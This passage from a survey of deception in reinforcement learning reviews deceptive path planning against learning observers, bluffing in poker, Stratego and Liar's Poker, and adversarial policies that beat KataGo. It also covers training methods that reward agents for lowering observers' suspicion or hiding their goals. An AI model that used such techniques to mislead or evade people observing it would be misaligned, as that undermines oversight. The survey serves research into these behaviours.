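DEAM was about as deceptive as the ambiguity agent with calculated Q-values, but did not need to know the rules of the grid in advance. The ambiguity agent with learned Q-values appears to be the most deceptive, but only because it sometimes wandered without reaching its goal, which made its destination hard to predict. DEAM's path cost was 1.1 times the optimum in the paper's headline figures, compared with 1.6 times for the ambiguity agent with learned Q-values, although the averages in the table imply larger detours for both.

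### Observers that can intervene

Making the real goal look less probable helps the agent only if it changes what the observer does. To test this, the DEAM researchers added a pirate that runs towards whichever goal looks most probable and tries to catch the agent there. In the grids, the pirate caught DEAM in 54.0% of trials, the ambiguity agent with calculated Q-values in 57.1% and the honest agent in 64.5%. It caught the ambiguity agent with learned Q-values in 79.5%, because that agent was so slow.

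DEAM's advantage over honesty was smaller than the researchers expected, which they attributed to two kinds of detour that wasted the agent's time. Some lowered the probability of the real goal but left it the most likely goal, so the pirate kept running towards it. Others sent the pirate to a decoy that was on the way to the real goal.

In *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025) planned routes that account for the observer's likely response. Their observer can place one obstacle, and puts it where it expects to delay the agent most, so the agent tries to make the observer choose a harmless spot. Methods designed for passive observers sometimes took the shortest path, or made detours towards decoys that did not affect where the observer would put the obstacle. Planning for the response tended to give shorter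 journeys when the observer intervened during a critical window, from steps 1 to 5 in one grid and 19 to 30 in another, but an older ambiguity method did better late in the second window. The agent calculated its routes from a known model of the observer and did no learning.

An observer that expects deception can limit what the agent gains from it. *Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) analyses a game in which a defender sends one unit of resources to one of two goals for each unit of time the attacker travels. The attacker wants as few units as possible at its real goal. At the start, one goal is more likely to be the real one, and both sides know this. On a grid with equal steps, the defender's strategy is to send a unit to the likely goal whenever a step brings the attacker closer to that goal than ever before, and to the other goal otherwise.

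Suppose the attacker's real goal is the likely one, 6 steps away. If it walks straight there, it meets 6 units. If it first takes 2 steps away and 2 steps back, the defender sends 4 units to the wrong goal, but still sends 6 to the right one during the remaining 6 steps. Rostobaya and colleagues prove that this attacker can never expect to face fewer units than if the defender had known its goal from the start.

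An attacker heading for the less likely goal can still benefit, for example by taking a route that also brings it closer to the likely one. In equilibrium, an attacker with the likely goal sometimes wanders too, and loses nothing by doing so. The defender therefore cannot conclude that an attacker who wanders is heading for the less likely goal.

### Police and robber

In *Learning Deceptive Strategies in Adversarial Settings*, Mareddy and Maity (2025) trained both sides of a similar game. A robber crosses a 7×7 grid to one of several exits. At every step, the police see the robber's position and send one unit to an exit. Both sides use deep Q-networks, which replace the Q-learning table with a neural network.

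Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way to guide learning. The robber gets a large reward for reaching its true exit, and penalties for delay, for hitting obstacles and for police units recently sent to that exit. The police do not know the true exit, so their reward depends on the robber's latest step. If the step brings the robber closer to just one exit, the police are rewarded for sending the unit there and penalized for sending it elsewhere. If the step brings the robber closer to several exits, they are rewarded for choosing the one with the lowest sum of remaining distance and units already sent. The police can therefore be rewarded for choosing the wrong exit if the robber's movement made it plausible.

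Mareddy and Maity measured the percentage of police units that went to fake exits. The first three columns of results below are for trained police facing different robbers, and the last is for police who chose exits at random.

| Setting | Shortest-path robber | Robber that visits a decoy first | Trained robber | Trained robber, random police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fake exit | 28.57 | 34.00 | 28.57 | 38.89 |
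| One fake exit, obstacles | 32.00 | 36.00 | 28.57 | 63.64 |
| Three fake exits | 57.14 | 66.00 | 44.44 | 64.29 |
| Three fake exits, obstacles | 57.14 | 80.50 | 78.23 | 80.26 |
| Exits move between episodes | 53.12 | 64.00 | 40.34 | 60.11 |
| Moving exits, obstacles | 52.76 | 60.22 | 72.25 | 70.26 |

Training helped the police in the simpler settings. With three fake exits and no obstacles, trained police wasted 44% of their units against the trained robber, while random police wasted 64%. But with obstacles and either three fake exits or moving exits, trained police wasted about as many units against the trained robber as random police did. Removing the shaped rewards raised the share of units wasted with one fake exit from 28.6% to 46.6%.

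The results give less support to the claim that the robber learned to deceive. Against trained police, the trained robber diverted a larger share than the shortest-path robber in only two of the six settings, both with obstacles. Part of that advantage may have come from better navigation, because the simple robbers collided with obstacles, which cut some of their runs short. The robber that always visited a decoy first diverted a larger share than the trained robber in five settings.

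However, the percentage of units diverted is a poor measure of the robber's success, which depends on how many units are waiting at the true exit. A robber that takes 7 steps and diverts two units (28.57%) meets five, while one that takes 14 steps and diverts seven (50%) meets seven. The trained robber may have done better than its percentages indicate, but Mareddy and Maity do not report the number of units at the true exit for each pairing.

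The game with one fake exit and no obstacles already had an equilibrium strategy from game theory. Police using it against the trained robber wasted 26% of their units, slightly less than the trained police did. Training is more useful in the larger settings, where no such solution was available.

### An observer that learns from each journey

In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026), the agent faces the same observer for 400 episodes. In each episode, the observer sees the first 40–60% of the route and gives a probability for each of five goals. After the episode, the observer sees the whole route and the true goal, and updates its model. The agent sees the observer's probabilities and can change its policy before the next episode.

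The observer is an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time and retains information from earlier items. It takes the agent's coordinates as input, so unlike the observer in the worked example, it can learn that a particular detour tends to lead to a particular goal. The researchers first trained it on honest shortest paths, then ran the 400 episodes on 49×49 and 100×100 grids with large obstacles. They repeated each experiment 100 times with different random seeds.

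The ambiguity agent deceived the observer fairly well at first, since the observer had seen only honest routes. But the agent kept using much the same route, and the observer learned where it led. DEAM also became less deceptive over time. By the last episode, the observer recognised the true goal early in both agents' journeys.

Adapting after every episode did not stop the observer from improving. The researchers tested a simple learner that added the observer's predictions to its reward and updated its policy after each episode. After the tenth journey, for example, the agent adjusts to the observer that has just watched it, but by the eleventh the observer has also learned from the tenth. The agent was always one update behind the observer, and its routes stayed much alike.

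The proposed method, Deceptive Meta Planning (DeMP), learns at two levels. At the lower level, it updates the policy after each episode, as the simple learner does. Let θ₀ be the policy's parameters at the start of a block of M episodes, and θₖ the parameters after k updates. Each update is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − α∇Lₖ(θₖ),

where α is the step size and Lₖ is a loss that the agent tries to reduce. The loss falls when the agent collects more reward, including a bonus for reaching the true goal that shrinks as the observer's probability for it rises. If the goal is worth 100 and the observer gave it 12%, the bonus is 88. The loss also includes a penalty that grows as the observer's probabilities move away from an even split, so the agent has a reason not to make the observer confident in a decoy either.

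At the upper level, DeMP adjusts the starting point of the block:

θ₀ ← θ₀ − β∇L(θ_M)

Here β is a second step size, and the gradient measures how changing θ₀ would affect the loss after all M updates. DeMP therefore trains a policy to stay deceptive after both sides have adapted, much as LOLA accounts for another learner's next step. The main experiments used M = 2. With M = 1, DeMP performed about as well as the simple learner, while very large values of M delayed the upper-level updates and made DeMP slightly less deceptive.

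The observer assigned the true goal a lower probability under DeMP than under any other method throughout the 400 episodes, on both sizes of grid. DeMP's routes kept changing and became more varied, so the observer could not rely on a single pattern. The variation made the routes slightly longer than those of the other methods.

In the paper's theoretical argument, DeMP succeeds because of a second-order term in the gradient, which captures how the agent's route will change the observer's next update. But the experiments used an approximation that leaves out second-order terms to save computation, so they show that the two-level method worked, but not that it worked by anticipating the observer's learning. The more varied routes could also explain much of the benefit.

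The researchers then stopped the agents and observers from learning after 50, 200 and 400 episodes, and added pirates that ran towards the goal the observer rated most probable. They ran 100 trials for each combination. The pirates caught every type of agent more often as the observer gained experience, but they caught DeMP least often at all three stages, and its capture rate rose most slowly.

The paper describes the choice of true goal in two ways, so it is unclear whether the goal stayed the same throughout a run. If it did, the observer could have learned which goal the agent preferred without relying much on its route. The decline of the fixed strategies would then be weaker evidence that the observer had learned to infer the goal despite their detours.

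The feedback also favours the agent. After every journey, DeMP receives the exact probability that the observer gave each goal, which a real adversary would have reason to keep secret. In practice, the agent might see only where a pursuer went, which would reveal at most the observer's top guess. The observer, meanwhile, makes only one small update after each episode, based on the latest journey. An observer that also reviewed older journeys might learn faster, and the experiments do not test whether DeMP could stay ahead of it with less feedback.

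## Bluffing and exploitation in two-player games

In the resource game of Rostobaya and colleagues, a defender that expected detours could limit what an attacker gained from them. In any two-player zero-sum game, a learner can likewise limit what an opponent gains from deception by playing an equilibrium policy. Such a policy guarantees a minimum expected return however the opponent plays, so the learner does not need to detect the deception. But trained networks only approximate equilibrium policies, and attackers have beaten some of the strongest networks.

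### What an equilibrium guarantees

Let v be the learner's expected return when both players use their equilibrium policies. By definition, the opponent cannot gain by changing only its own policy. The opponent's gain is the learner's loss, so changing that policy cannot reduce the learner's expected return below v. This holds even if the opponent knows the learner's policy in full, as long as it cannot predict the learner's random choices.

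A poker game with a single bet shows what bluffing can still achieve. The pot holds 1 unit. The first player gets a strong or a weak hand with equal probability, and the second player has a middling hand that beats only the weak one. The first player sees its hand, then checks or bets 1 unit. If it checks, the better hand wins the pot. If it bets, the second player can either fold and give up the pot or call by matching the bet, in which case the better hand wins the pot and both bets.

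In equilibrium, the first player bets every strong hand and half of its weak ones, so a third of its bets are bluffs. The second player calls half the time. The bluffing rate leaves the second player indifferent between calling and folding, and the calling rate leaves the first player indifferent between betting a weak hand and not betting it.

- The second player earns 0 by folding. If a share b of bets are bluffs, calling wins 2 units (the pot and the bet) with probability b and loses 1 otherwise. The two options are equal when 2b − (1 − b) = 0, so b = 1/3.
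- The first player earns 0 by checking a weak hand. If the second player calls with probability c, a bluff loses 1 unit with probability c and wins the pot otherwise. The two options are equal when (1 − c) − c = 0, so c = 1/2.

The first player averages 1.5 units with a strong hand and 0 with a weak one, or 0.75 overall. If the first player never bluffed, the second player would fold to every bet, and the first player would average only 0.5. Although the bluffs themselves earn nothing on average, they raise the first player's winnings with strong hands because the second player now calls half of those bets too.

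The second player can hold the first player's average to 0.75 by calling half the time, even if the first player bluffs with every weak hand. Calling every bet would exploit this excessive bluffing and cut the average to 0.5, but if the first player then stopped bluffing, the average would rise to 1. Equilibrium play gives up some chances to exploit mistakes in return for safety.

A player who folds to a bluff acts as though the bluffer's hand were strong, and the bluffer gains. But the player still correctly believes that a third of bets are bluffs. Individual bluffs can therefore work, but the guarantee limits what they earn on average. It applies only to a policy that has finished training, because an opponent can still steer a learner that keeps updating.

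### How self-play produces bluffs

Self-play can produce bluffing even if the only reward is winning. If two learners play the one-bet game and the first bets only strong hands, the second learns to fold to every bet. When the first player happens to bet a weak hand, it wins the pot, so it bets weak hands more often until calling becomes profitable. The second player then calls more, bluffing starts to lose money, and the first player cuts back. Simple learners can cycle around the equilibrium like this indefinitely.

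Poker researchers dealt with the cycling by averaging policies. When two regret-minimising learners play each other in a zero-sum game, their average policies approach an equilibrium (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022, *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*). Counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for poker, minimises regret separately at each decision point. The best-known poker programs are DeepStack and Libratus for two players and Pluribus for several (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Reasoning*). The payoff in poker is money, so these programs bluff because it is profitable. They receive no separate reward for misleading an opponent.

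Perolat and colleagues' own program, DeepNash, damps the cycling by changing the reward. Let π be the player's policy and ρ the opponent's, and let each have a reference policy. If the player takes action a and the opponent takes action b, the player's reward becomes

r − η log[π(a)/π_ref(a)] + η log[ρ(b)/ρ_ref(b)],

where r is the real reward and η sets the strength of the damping. A player pays for choosing an action more often than its reference policy does, and the opponent receives the payment, so the game stays zero-sum. In simple matrix games, learning with this reward settles at one point. That point becomes the new reference, and repeating the process provably leads to an equilibrium of the original game. DeepNash approximates this procedure with a neural network.

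### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. When two pieces meet, both players see what they are, and the lower-ranked piece usually leaves the board. DeepNash trained only by self-play and did not explicitly estimate what the opponent's pieces were.

DeepNash still made moves that a human would call bluffs. In one match, it chased an opponent's 8 with a Scout, a weak piece worth 2, as if it were the 10. The opponent tried to capture the Scout with the Spy, the only piece that can attack and beat a 10, and lost the Spy. In another match, DeepNash moved its hidden 10 like a weaker piece, and the opponent attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8. DeepNash also passed up taking a 6 with its 9, probably because the capture would have revealed the 9. Perolat and colleagues use words like "bluffing" to describe how the play looks to a human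 observer, and they did not train DeepNash to bluff.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked online matches in April 2022. According to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), this record overstated DeepNash's strength because most top players had left the site by then and its opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

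Sokota and colleagues built a stronger program, Ataraxos, which also learns from the outcomes of games against itself. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in Stratego's history, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. Training cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash. In Barrage, a shorter version of the game that calls for more bluffing, Ataraxos won all four of its 50-game series against three of the top four players.

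Players noticed that Ataraxos used some bluffs less often than humans do, and used others that humans consider too risky. Its movements also revealed less about its pieces. Human convention therefore seems a poor guide to how much bluffing is optimal, though this conclusion rests on players' impressions, not measured frequencies.

Ataraxos also shows how self-play can produce tricks that fail against other opponents. Before each move, it simulates how the game might continue and adjusts its policy, with a penalty for straying too far from what it learned in training. This search raised its rating from 2,095 to 2,218. Without the penalty, its rating fell to 1,733 because the search found moves that exploited quirks of its own network.

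Simpler methods can also work in games with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used policy gradient self-play with a reward based only on whether the agent won or lost. Their agent beat the two strongest human players of Generals.io, a real-time strategy game, by 189–67 and 32–18.

### Liar's Poker

The rules of Liar's Poker allow false claims. Each player holds a private set of digits and bids on how often a digit appears across all hands, such as "four 2s". The next player must raise the bid or challenge it. If everyone challenges, the bidder can stand by the bid or replace it once with a higher one. The final bidder wins 1 unit from each opponent if the bid was right and pays each opponent 1 unit if it was wrong.

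Dewey and colleagues trained an agent called Solly by adapting DeepNash's method. Each player has three digits drawn from 1 to 3 in the 3×3 game, and five digits drawn from 1 to 5 in the 5×5 game.

| Game | Opponents | Hands | Solly's win rate | Solly's winnings per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3, two players | Elite humans | 100 | 48% | −4 ± 10 |
| 5×5, two players | Elite humans | 100 | 55% | 10 ± 10 |
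| 3×3, three players | Two elite humans | 100 | 54% | 17 ± 15 |
| 3×3, two players | GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | 60% | 19 ± 3 |
| 3×3, two players | OpenAI o3 | 1,000 | 55% | 9 ± 3 |
| 3×3, two players | Agent trained to exploit Solly | 1,000 | 44% | −12 ± 3 |

*Results from Dewey and colleagues, with standard errors.*

Solly's human opponents had played for high stakes on Wall Street. Its results against them are compatible with equal skill, given only 100 hands per setting. The language models did clearly worse than Solly. GPT-4.1 and o3 calculated probabilities from their own digits and mostly assumed that Solly's bids were honest. Newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also did worse than Solly when they played without help.

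In the three-player game, Solly replaced a challenged bid in about 33% of hands, while each human did so in about 8%. Dewey and colleagues interpret this as more bluffing, since a new bid on a different digit suggests that the first may have been a bluff. A replacement bid can also be honest, so the figure isn't a direct count of bluffs. Solly learned to replace bids from the units it won and lost, with no bonus for misleading anyone.

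The last row of the table shows that Solly is not at equilibrium. Dewey and colleagues froze its policy and trained another agent to beat it. A player's exploitability is how much its worst possible opponent can earn above the value of the game. In the one-bet game, if the second player called only a quarter of bets, the first could bluff with every weak hand and average 0.875 instead of 0.75, so the second player's exploitability would be 0.125. In large games, nobody can calculate the worst possible opponent. A trained exploiter gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better one might win more.

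### Wrestlers that fall over

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues searched for such opponents in games between simulated humanoid robots. The victims had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. The researchers froze each victim's policy, which made beating it an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps.

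In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversary won 86% of the time as the blocker, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why the adversary was winning, Gleave and colleagues fixed the runner's view of its opponent at a typical starting position. The runner then beat the adversary 99% of the time, but it did worse against a normal blocker, which now won 78% of the time. The adversary had therefore been winning through what the runner observed.

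In Sumo, where falling means losing, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle the adversary. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did. The adversary also did much worse in a version with four-legged robots, where it controlled fewer of the victim's inputs.

Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. A runner retrained only on the adversary lost its skill against normal blockers, but one trained on both kept most of it, with the normal blocker winning 57% of games. New adversaries then beat the retrained runners at least as often as the first had beaten the original, but by lying down where the runners would trip over them rather than by confusing them. By contrast, *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) reports that training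 against its stronger adversaries made victims substantially more resistant to attacks from several algorithms.

### Superhuman Go programs

The robots were not especially skilled, so better players might have been harder to fool. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The researchers could query KataGo's network but not see its parameters.

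Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search ahead. A simple rule against early passing stopped it completely, so the researchers trained another adversary against the protected version. This one lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the ring. Training the second adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

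The second adversary won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. At 10 million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games, yet it lost to amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the adversary's strategy from game records and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary's win rate eventually fell to almost zero. After further training, the adversary used a variation of the same trick to win 47% of games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

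In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was extra training on ring positions, which later KataGo networks had already received. For the second, they put another version of KataGo through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns training. For the third, they trained a new program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's original design was the cause of the weakness.

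| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
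| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

*Results from Tseng and colleagues.*

Each round of training taught the defender to beat the attackers it had already met, usually more than 95% of the time, but did not teach it a general rule about rings. In the "gift" attack, KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit, and the rules then prevented it from recapturing.

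The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker almost stopped winning when the defender searched more. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the win rate of the 65% attack fell to 27% when the defender searched 65,536 positions. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer pointed out that there are combinatorially many possible ring positions, so an attacker that finds one weakness has little reason to look for others, while a defender has to deal with all of them.

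The vision transformer's failure suggests that the problem lies in self-play or in deep learning more generally. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only opponents of equal strength may never explore the positions that would expose its mistakes. They suggest that methods like DeepNash's might be more robust, but did not test them on Go. Ataraxos's match against Niemeijer is only weak evidence about robustness, since Go players had used KataGo for years without finding the ring attack.

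### Deception or unfamiliar input

To test whether the victims simply failed when they saw something new, Gleave and colleagues matched them against opponents that moved at random or lay limp. These opponents won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo, so unfamiliarity alone was not enough to beat the victims there. They won 30–50% in the penalty shootout Kick and Defend, where unfamiliarity could explain much of the adversary's success.

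An optimised input isn't necessarily deceptive. By the working definition used so far, the victim must act as if something false were true. KataGo meets this condition because it played as though the ring were safe, and it typically rated its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring. It is hard to name any false statement that, if true, would make the fallen runner's movements sensible. The survey by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues requires the victim's action to be a rational response to its belief, which fits KataGo much better than the runner.

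One objection to calling the ring attack deceptive is that both Go players see the whole board, so the adversary conceals no fact and sends no false signal, and KataGo simply misjudges the position. Someone who thinks deception requires a hidden fact would call the attack a trap instead. Some studies offer no basis for deciding whether such an attack is deceptive. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, cite a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39% of which gave no formal definition of deception.

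Better training could in principle eliminate a Go agent's losses to the ring attack, since a perfect player would never fall for it. But it can only limit losses to bluffs in poker, where even a perfect player would fold to some bluffs because it cannot see the other hand.

### More players and mixed motives

The guarantee depends on the opponent gaining only what the learner loses. With three players, two can profit together at the third's expense. Suppose each player picks heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1 unit. If all three choose at random, each averages 0 and nobody can gain by changing policy alone. But if two of them secretly agree on the same random choice each round, the third differs half the time and loses an average of 1 unit per round, whatever policy it uses.

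Players can have a similar effect without agreeing on anything. When Solly played two copies of o3, one copy won 15 units per 100 rounds, the other lost 12 and Solly lost 3. Dewey and colleagues suspect that each copy's predictable bids revealed its hand to the other. A game may also have several equilibria, and policies from different equilibria may not work together. A program can still play well without the guarantee, as Pluribus did against human professionals, though most hands in the game it played soon come down to two players.

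The guarantee can fail even between two players when their motives are mixed. Suppose each player earns 1 if both choose the same side and 0 otherwise. Both choosing right is an equilibrium, but a partner who promises right and goes left reduces both players' returns from 1 to 0. A player can protect itself by ignoring the promise and flipping a coin, which earns 0.5 on average whatever the partner does. With an honest partner, that is half of what it could have earned by trusting the promise.

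## Hidden-role games with agents trained from scratch

In a hidden-role game, each player has a secret role, and the players must work out from one another's behaviour who is on their side. Usually a large team of ordinary players faces a few infiltrators who know everyone's role. Werewolf, Avalon and Among Us are popular examples.

Infiltrators do better if the others don't identify them, so deception should raise their return. Some researchers have rewarded agents directly for deceiving, while others have rewarded them only for playing well and then looked for deception in the results.

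### Rescue the General

Aitchison and colleagues designed Rescue the General so that agents need help from players they cannot identify. In the main scenario, four blue soldiers, one red and one green move around a 32-by-32-tile map. The blue soldiers know which direction a general is in, and at least two of them must drag the general to the edge of the map. The red soldier must find and shoot the general. The green soldier harvests trees and is unaffected by what happens to the general.

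Soldiers can move one tile at a time or shoot in one of four directions, and they cannot talk. Red can see six tiles away and the others five. Each soldier has its own identifying colour, so the others can keep track of what it has done. Only red can see which team nearby soldiers belong to, so blue soldiers can't see who their teammates are.

| Event | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| General killed | 10 | 0 | −10 |
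| General rescued | −10 | 0 | Brings total to 10 |
| Time runs out | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Green harvests a tree | 0 | 1 | 0 |

*Main rewards in Rescue the General. Blue also earns small rewards for reaching and moving the general.*

Limited vision makes it harder to judge which actions are suspicious. If red fires at the general, a blue soldier who knows that red can see the general will treat the shot as strong evidence against red, but one who doesn't know the general is there may not find it suspicious. Red therefore has to estimate what the others know in order to deceive them well.

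### A reward for lowering suspicion

Aitchison and colleagues gave some red agents an extra reward, which they call Bayesian belief manipulation. Suppose an observer sees a player take action a. Let π_z(a) be the probability that a player with role z would take that action in the same situation, and let P(z) be the observer's earlier belief that the player has role z. By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies its belief in the player's true role by

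ρ = π_true(a) / Σ_z π_z(a) P(z).

The bonus, −log ρ, is positive if the action makes the true role look less likely and negative if it makes that role look more likely.

Suppose a blue observer thinks a soldier is red with probability 0.2, blue with 0.6 and green with 0.2, which are the proportions among the other five soldiers. The soldier is in fact red. It makes a move that red players make with probability 0.5 and that blue and green players each make with probability 0.1. The denominator of ρ is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.18, so ρ is 2.78. The observer's belief that the soldier is red rises to 0.56, and the bonus is −1.02.

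Suppose instead that the soldier makes a move that green players make with probability 0.5 and that red and blue players each make with probability 0.1. The denominator is again 0.18, but ρ is 0.1/0.18, or 0.56. The belief in red falls to 0.11, and the bonus is +0.59.

A move that is equally likely for every role earns no bonus. Neither does any move in front of an observer who is already certain of the player's role, so red has no incentive to keep trying to deceive that observer. The logarithms add up over a game. If an observer's belief that the player is red falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the bonuses from that observer total log 4, or 1.39, before discounting, however the belief changed in between.

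Red cannot see the other players' beliefs, so a second neural network, the deception module, estimates them. It learns to predict the other players' roles and actions, and what those players would predict about Red's, using their actual predictions as training data. After training, the researchers discard the module, and Red plays using only its own observations. The formula treats observers as Bayesian reasoners, although the agents in the experiment did not explicitly use Bayes' rule. Starace and colleagues note that the method also needs discrete, observable actions and a stable set of agents with identifiable roles.

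### What the bonus changed

Aitchison and colleagues trained two groups of agents, with four runs per group and 300 million interactions per run. In one group, red received the bonus, which they set to provide about a quarter of its total reward. In the other, red received only the game's own rewards. In half of the training games, they removed a player from a randomly chosen team before the start, because otherwise one team sometimes dominated and the other could not make progress.

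| | Red without bonus | Red with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Blue's average probability for players' true roles | 0.707 ± 0.07 | 0.617 ± 0.08 |
| Red's score | −8.71 ± 0.04 | −7.21 ± 0.58 |

*Results at the end of training from Aitchison and colleagues, with 95% confidence intervals.*

The improvement in red's score is small but statistically clear, since the intervals are far apart. If every game had ended in a rescue or a killing, the scores would mean that red won about 6% of games without the bonus and 14% with it. Blue took longer to learn a winning strategy against deceptive opponents but ended up with the same result.

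The evidence that red misled blue is weaker. Blue's beliefs differed by 0.09 between the two groups, with a margin of error of roughly 0.11, so four runs per group are too few to rule out chance.

Aitchison and colleagues also conclude that the deceptive red agents left blue worse informed than if it had made no observations. They base this on an estimate that a blue player would score 0.659 by using only its own role and the number of players in each role. Both intervals contain that figure, so the data do not establish this conclusion either. The figure is also hard to reproduce. A blue player who gave each of the other five soldiers the probabilities in the worked example would average 0.53 across all six players, or 0.45 on the geometric average that the paper uses. If 0.45 is the right baseline, blue learned something useful about roles in both groups.

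Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive. Blue acted honestly against both kinds of red agent, as expected of players who need their teammates to recognise them. Surprisingly, green started out honest but became increasingly deceptive without being rewarded for it. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had learned to pass for green, so green had to avoid looking green to escape blue's hostility. This explanation makes most sense for the runs with the bonus, since red did not learn to deceive in the others.

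### Hiding a goal without modelling the observer

The bonus in Rescue the General depends on estimating each observer's beliefs. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, developed a method that does not need a model of the observer. One agent knows which of two goals carries a reward in the current episode, while a second agent has to infer this by watching the first. The informed agent trains alone, and maximises

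E[reward] + β I(action; goal | state).

The second term is β times the mutual information between the agent's action and its goal, which measures how much its actions reveal about the goal on average. A positive β rewards the agent for revealing its goal, and a negative β rewards it for hiding the goal.

To calculate the information, let π_g be the agent's policy when its goal is g, and let π₀ be the average of its policies over all goals. In each state s, the information is the average over goals of

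Σ_a π_g(a | s) log [π_g(a | s) / π₀(a | s)].

Suppose the two goals are equally likely, and the agent always goes left for one and right for the other. The average policy is then an even split between left and right, and the action reveals one bit, which is enough to identify the goal. If the agent goes up for both goals, the action reveals nothing about the goal.

Strouse and colleagues tested this in a 5×5 gridworld with goals in the two top corners. With negative β, the informed agent went up as far as it could before turning towards its goal, without losing any reward. The researchers then fixed its policy and trained a second agent to watch it and reach the same goal. The second agent took about 30% longer when the informed agent hid its goal than when it revealed the goal. They trained ten of these second agents for each informed agent and reported the best, so the delay was not simply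 due to poor learners.

In another game, the informed agent had to take a longer route to hide its goal. It could pick up a nearby key that opened only one door, or a master key that was further away. The second agent had a shorter path to the doors, so it would win the race if it learned the goal early. When the researchers rewarded hiding, the informed agent learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs, even though this reduced its reward while it was training alone. Second agents that trained against these informed agents won or tied much less than half the time, while those facing agents that took the direct route nearly always won or tied.

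This method rewards only hiding, whereas red earns the most reward in Rescue the General by making observers think its true role is less likely than they did at the start. Hiding is more robust, however, than imitating green, which stops working once observers learn to expect it. If an agent's actions are independent of its goal, no observer can infer the goal from them.

### How a losing side stops learning

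*Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022) uses a game that resembles Among Us and gives agents no reward for deception itself. Four crewmates collect fuel cells from the corners of a map and deposit them in the middle, while one impostor tries to freeze them with a short-range beam. Frozen players can do nothing for the rest of the game. Only the impostor knows the roles.

A vote begins when a crewmate outside the beam's range sees another crewmate being frozen, or 200 steps after the last vote. The players then spend 25 steps in a voting room, where they can see one another's votes and change their own. A player with at least half of the final votes goes to jail. The crew wins by depositing enough fuel or jailing the impostor, and the impostor wins when only one crewmate remains active. Each member of the winning team gets 4 points, and each member of the losing team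 loses 4. Players also get smaller rewards for handling fuel and for freezing crewmates, and a penalty for being frozen.

The researchers trained a standard policy gradient agent ten times, for a billion steps each. They then did ten more runs with a modified agent, which had to predict the other players' roles during training. Its value estimates during training also used the true roles and the distances to other players. The part of the agent that chose actions never received this information.

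| Main result at the end of training | Standard agent | Modified agent |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor wins by freezing | 10 runs | 5 runs |
| Crew wins by voting | 0 runs | 3 runs |
| Crew wins by completing the task | 0 runs | 2 runs |

*Results from Kopparapu and colleagues.*

Kopparapu and colleagues call these outcomes equilibria, by which they mean self-reinforcing patterns that training settles into, not Nash equilibria. Which of several patterns emerges depends on which side gets ahead. That side then ends games so efficiently that the other gets too little feedback to learn a counter-strategy.

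To learn, a policy gradient agent needs some of its choices to lead to better results than others. If the impostor nearly always freezes three crewmates quickly, almost every game ends in the same loss for the crew, whatever they try. Voting makes this worse because it requires coordination. With all five players active, jailing the impostor takes three votes. If each of the four crewmates votes for the impostor one time in twenty, independently of the others, at least three will do so in only about one in 2,000 voting rounds. A crewmate who votes correctly without enough support gets the same result as one who votes wrongly, so training does little to reinforce the correct vote. The same problem affects an impostor whose crew always jails it at the first vote.

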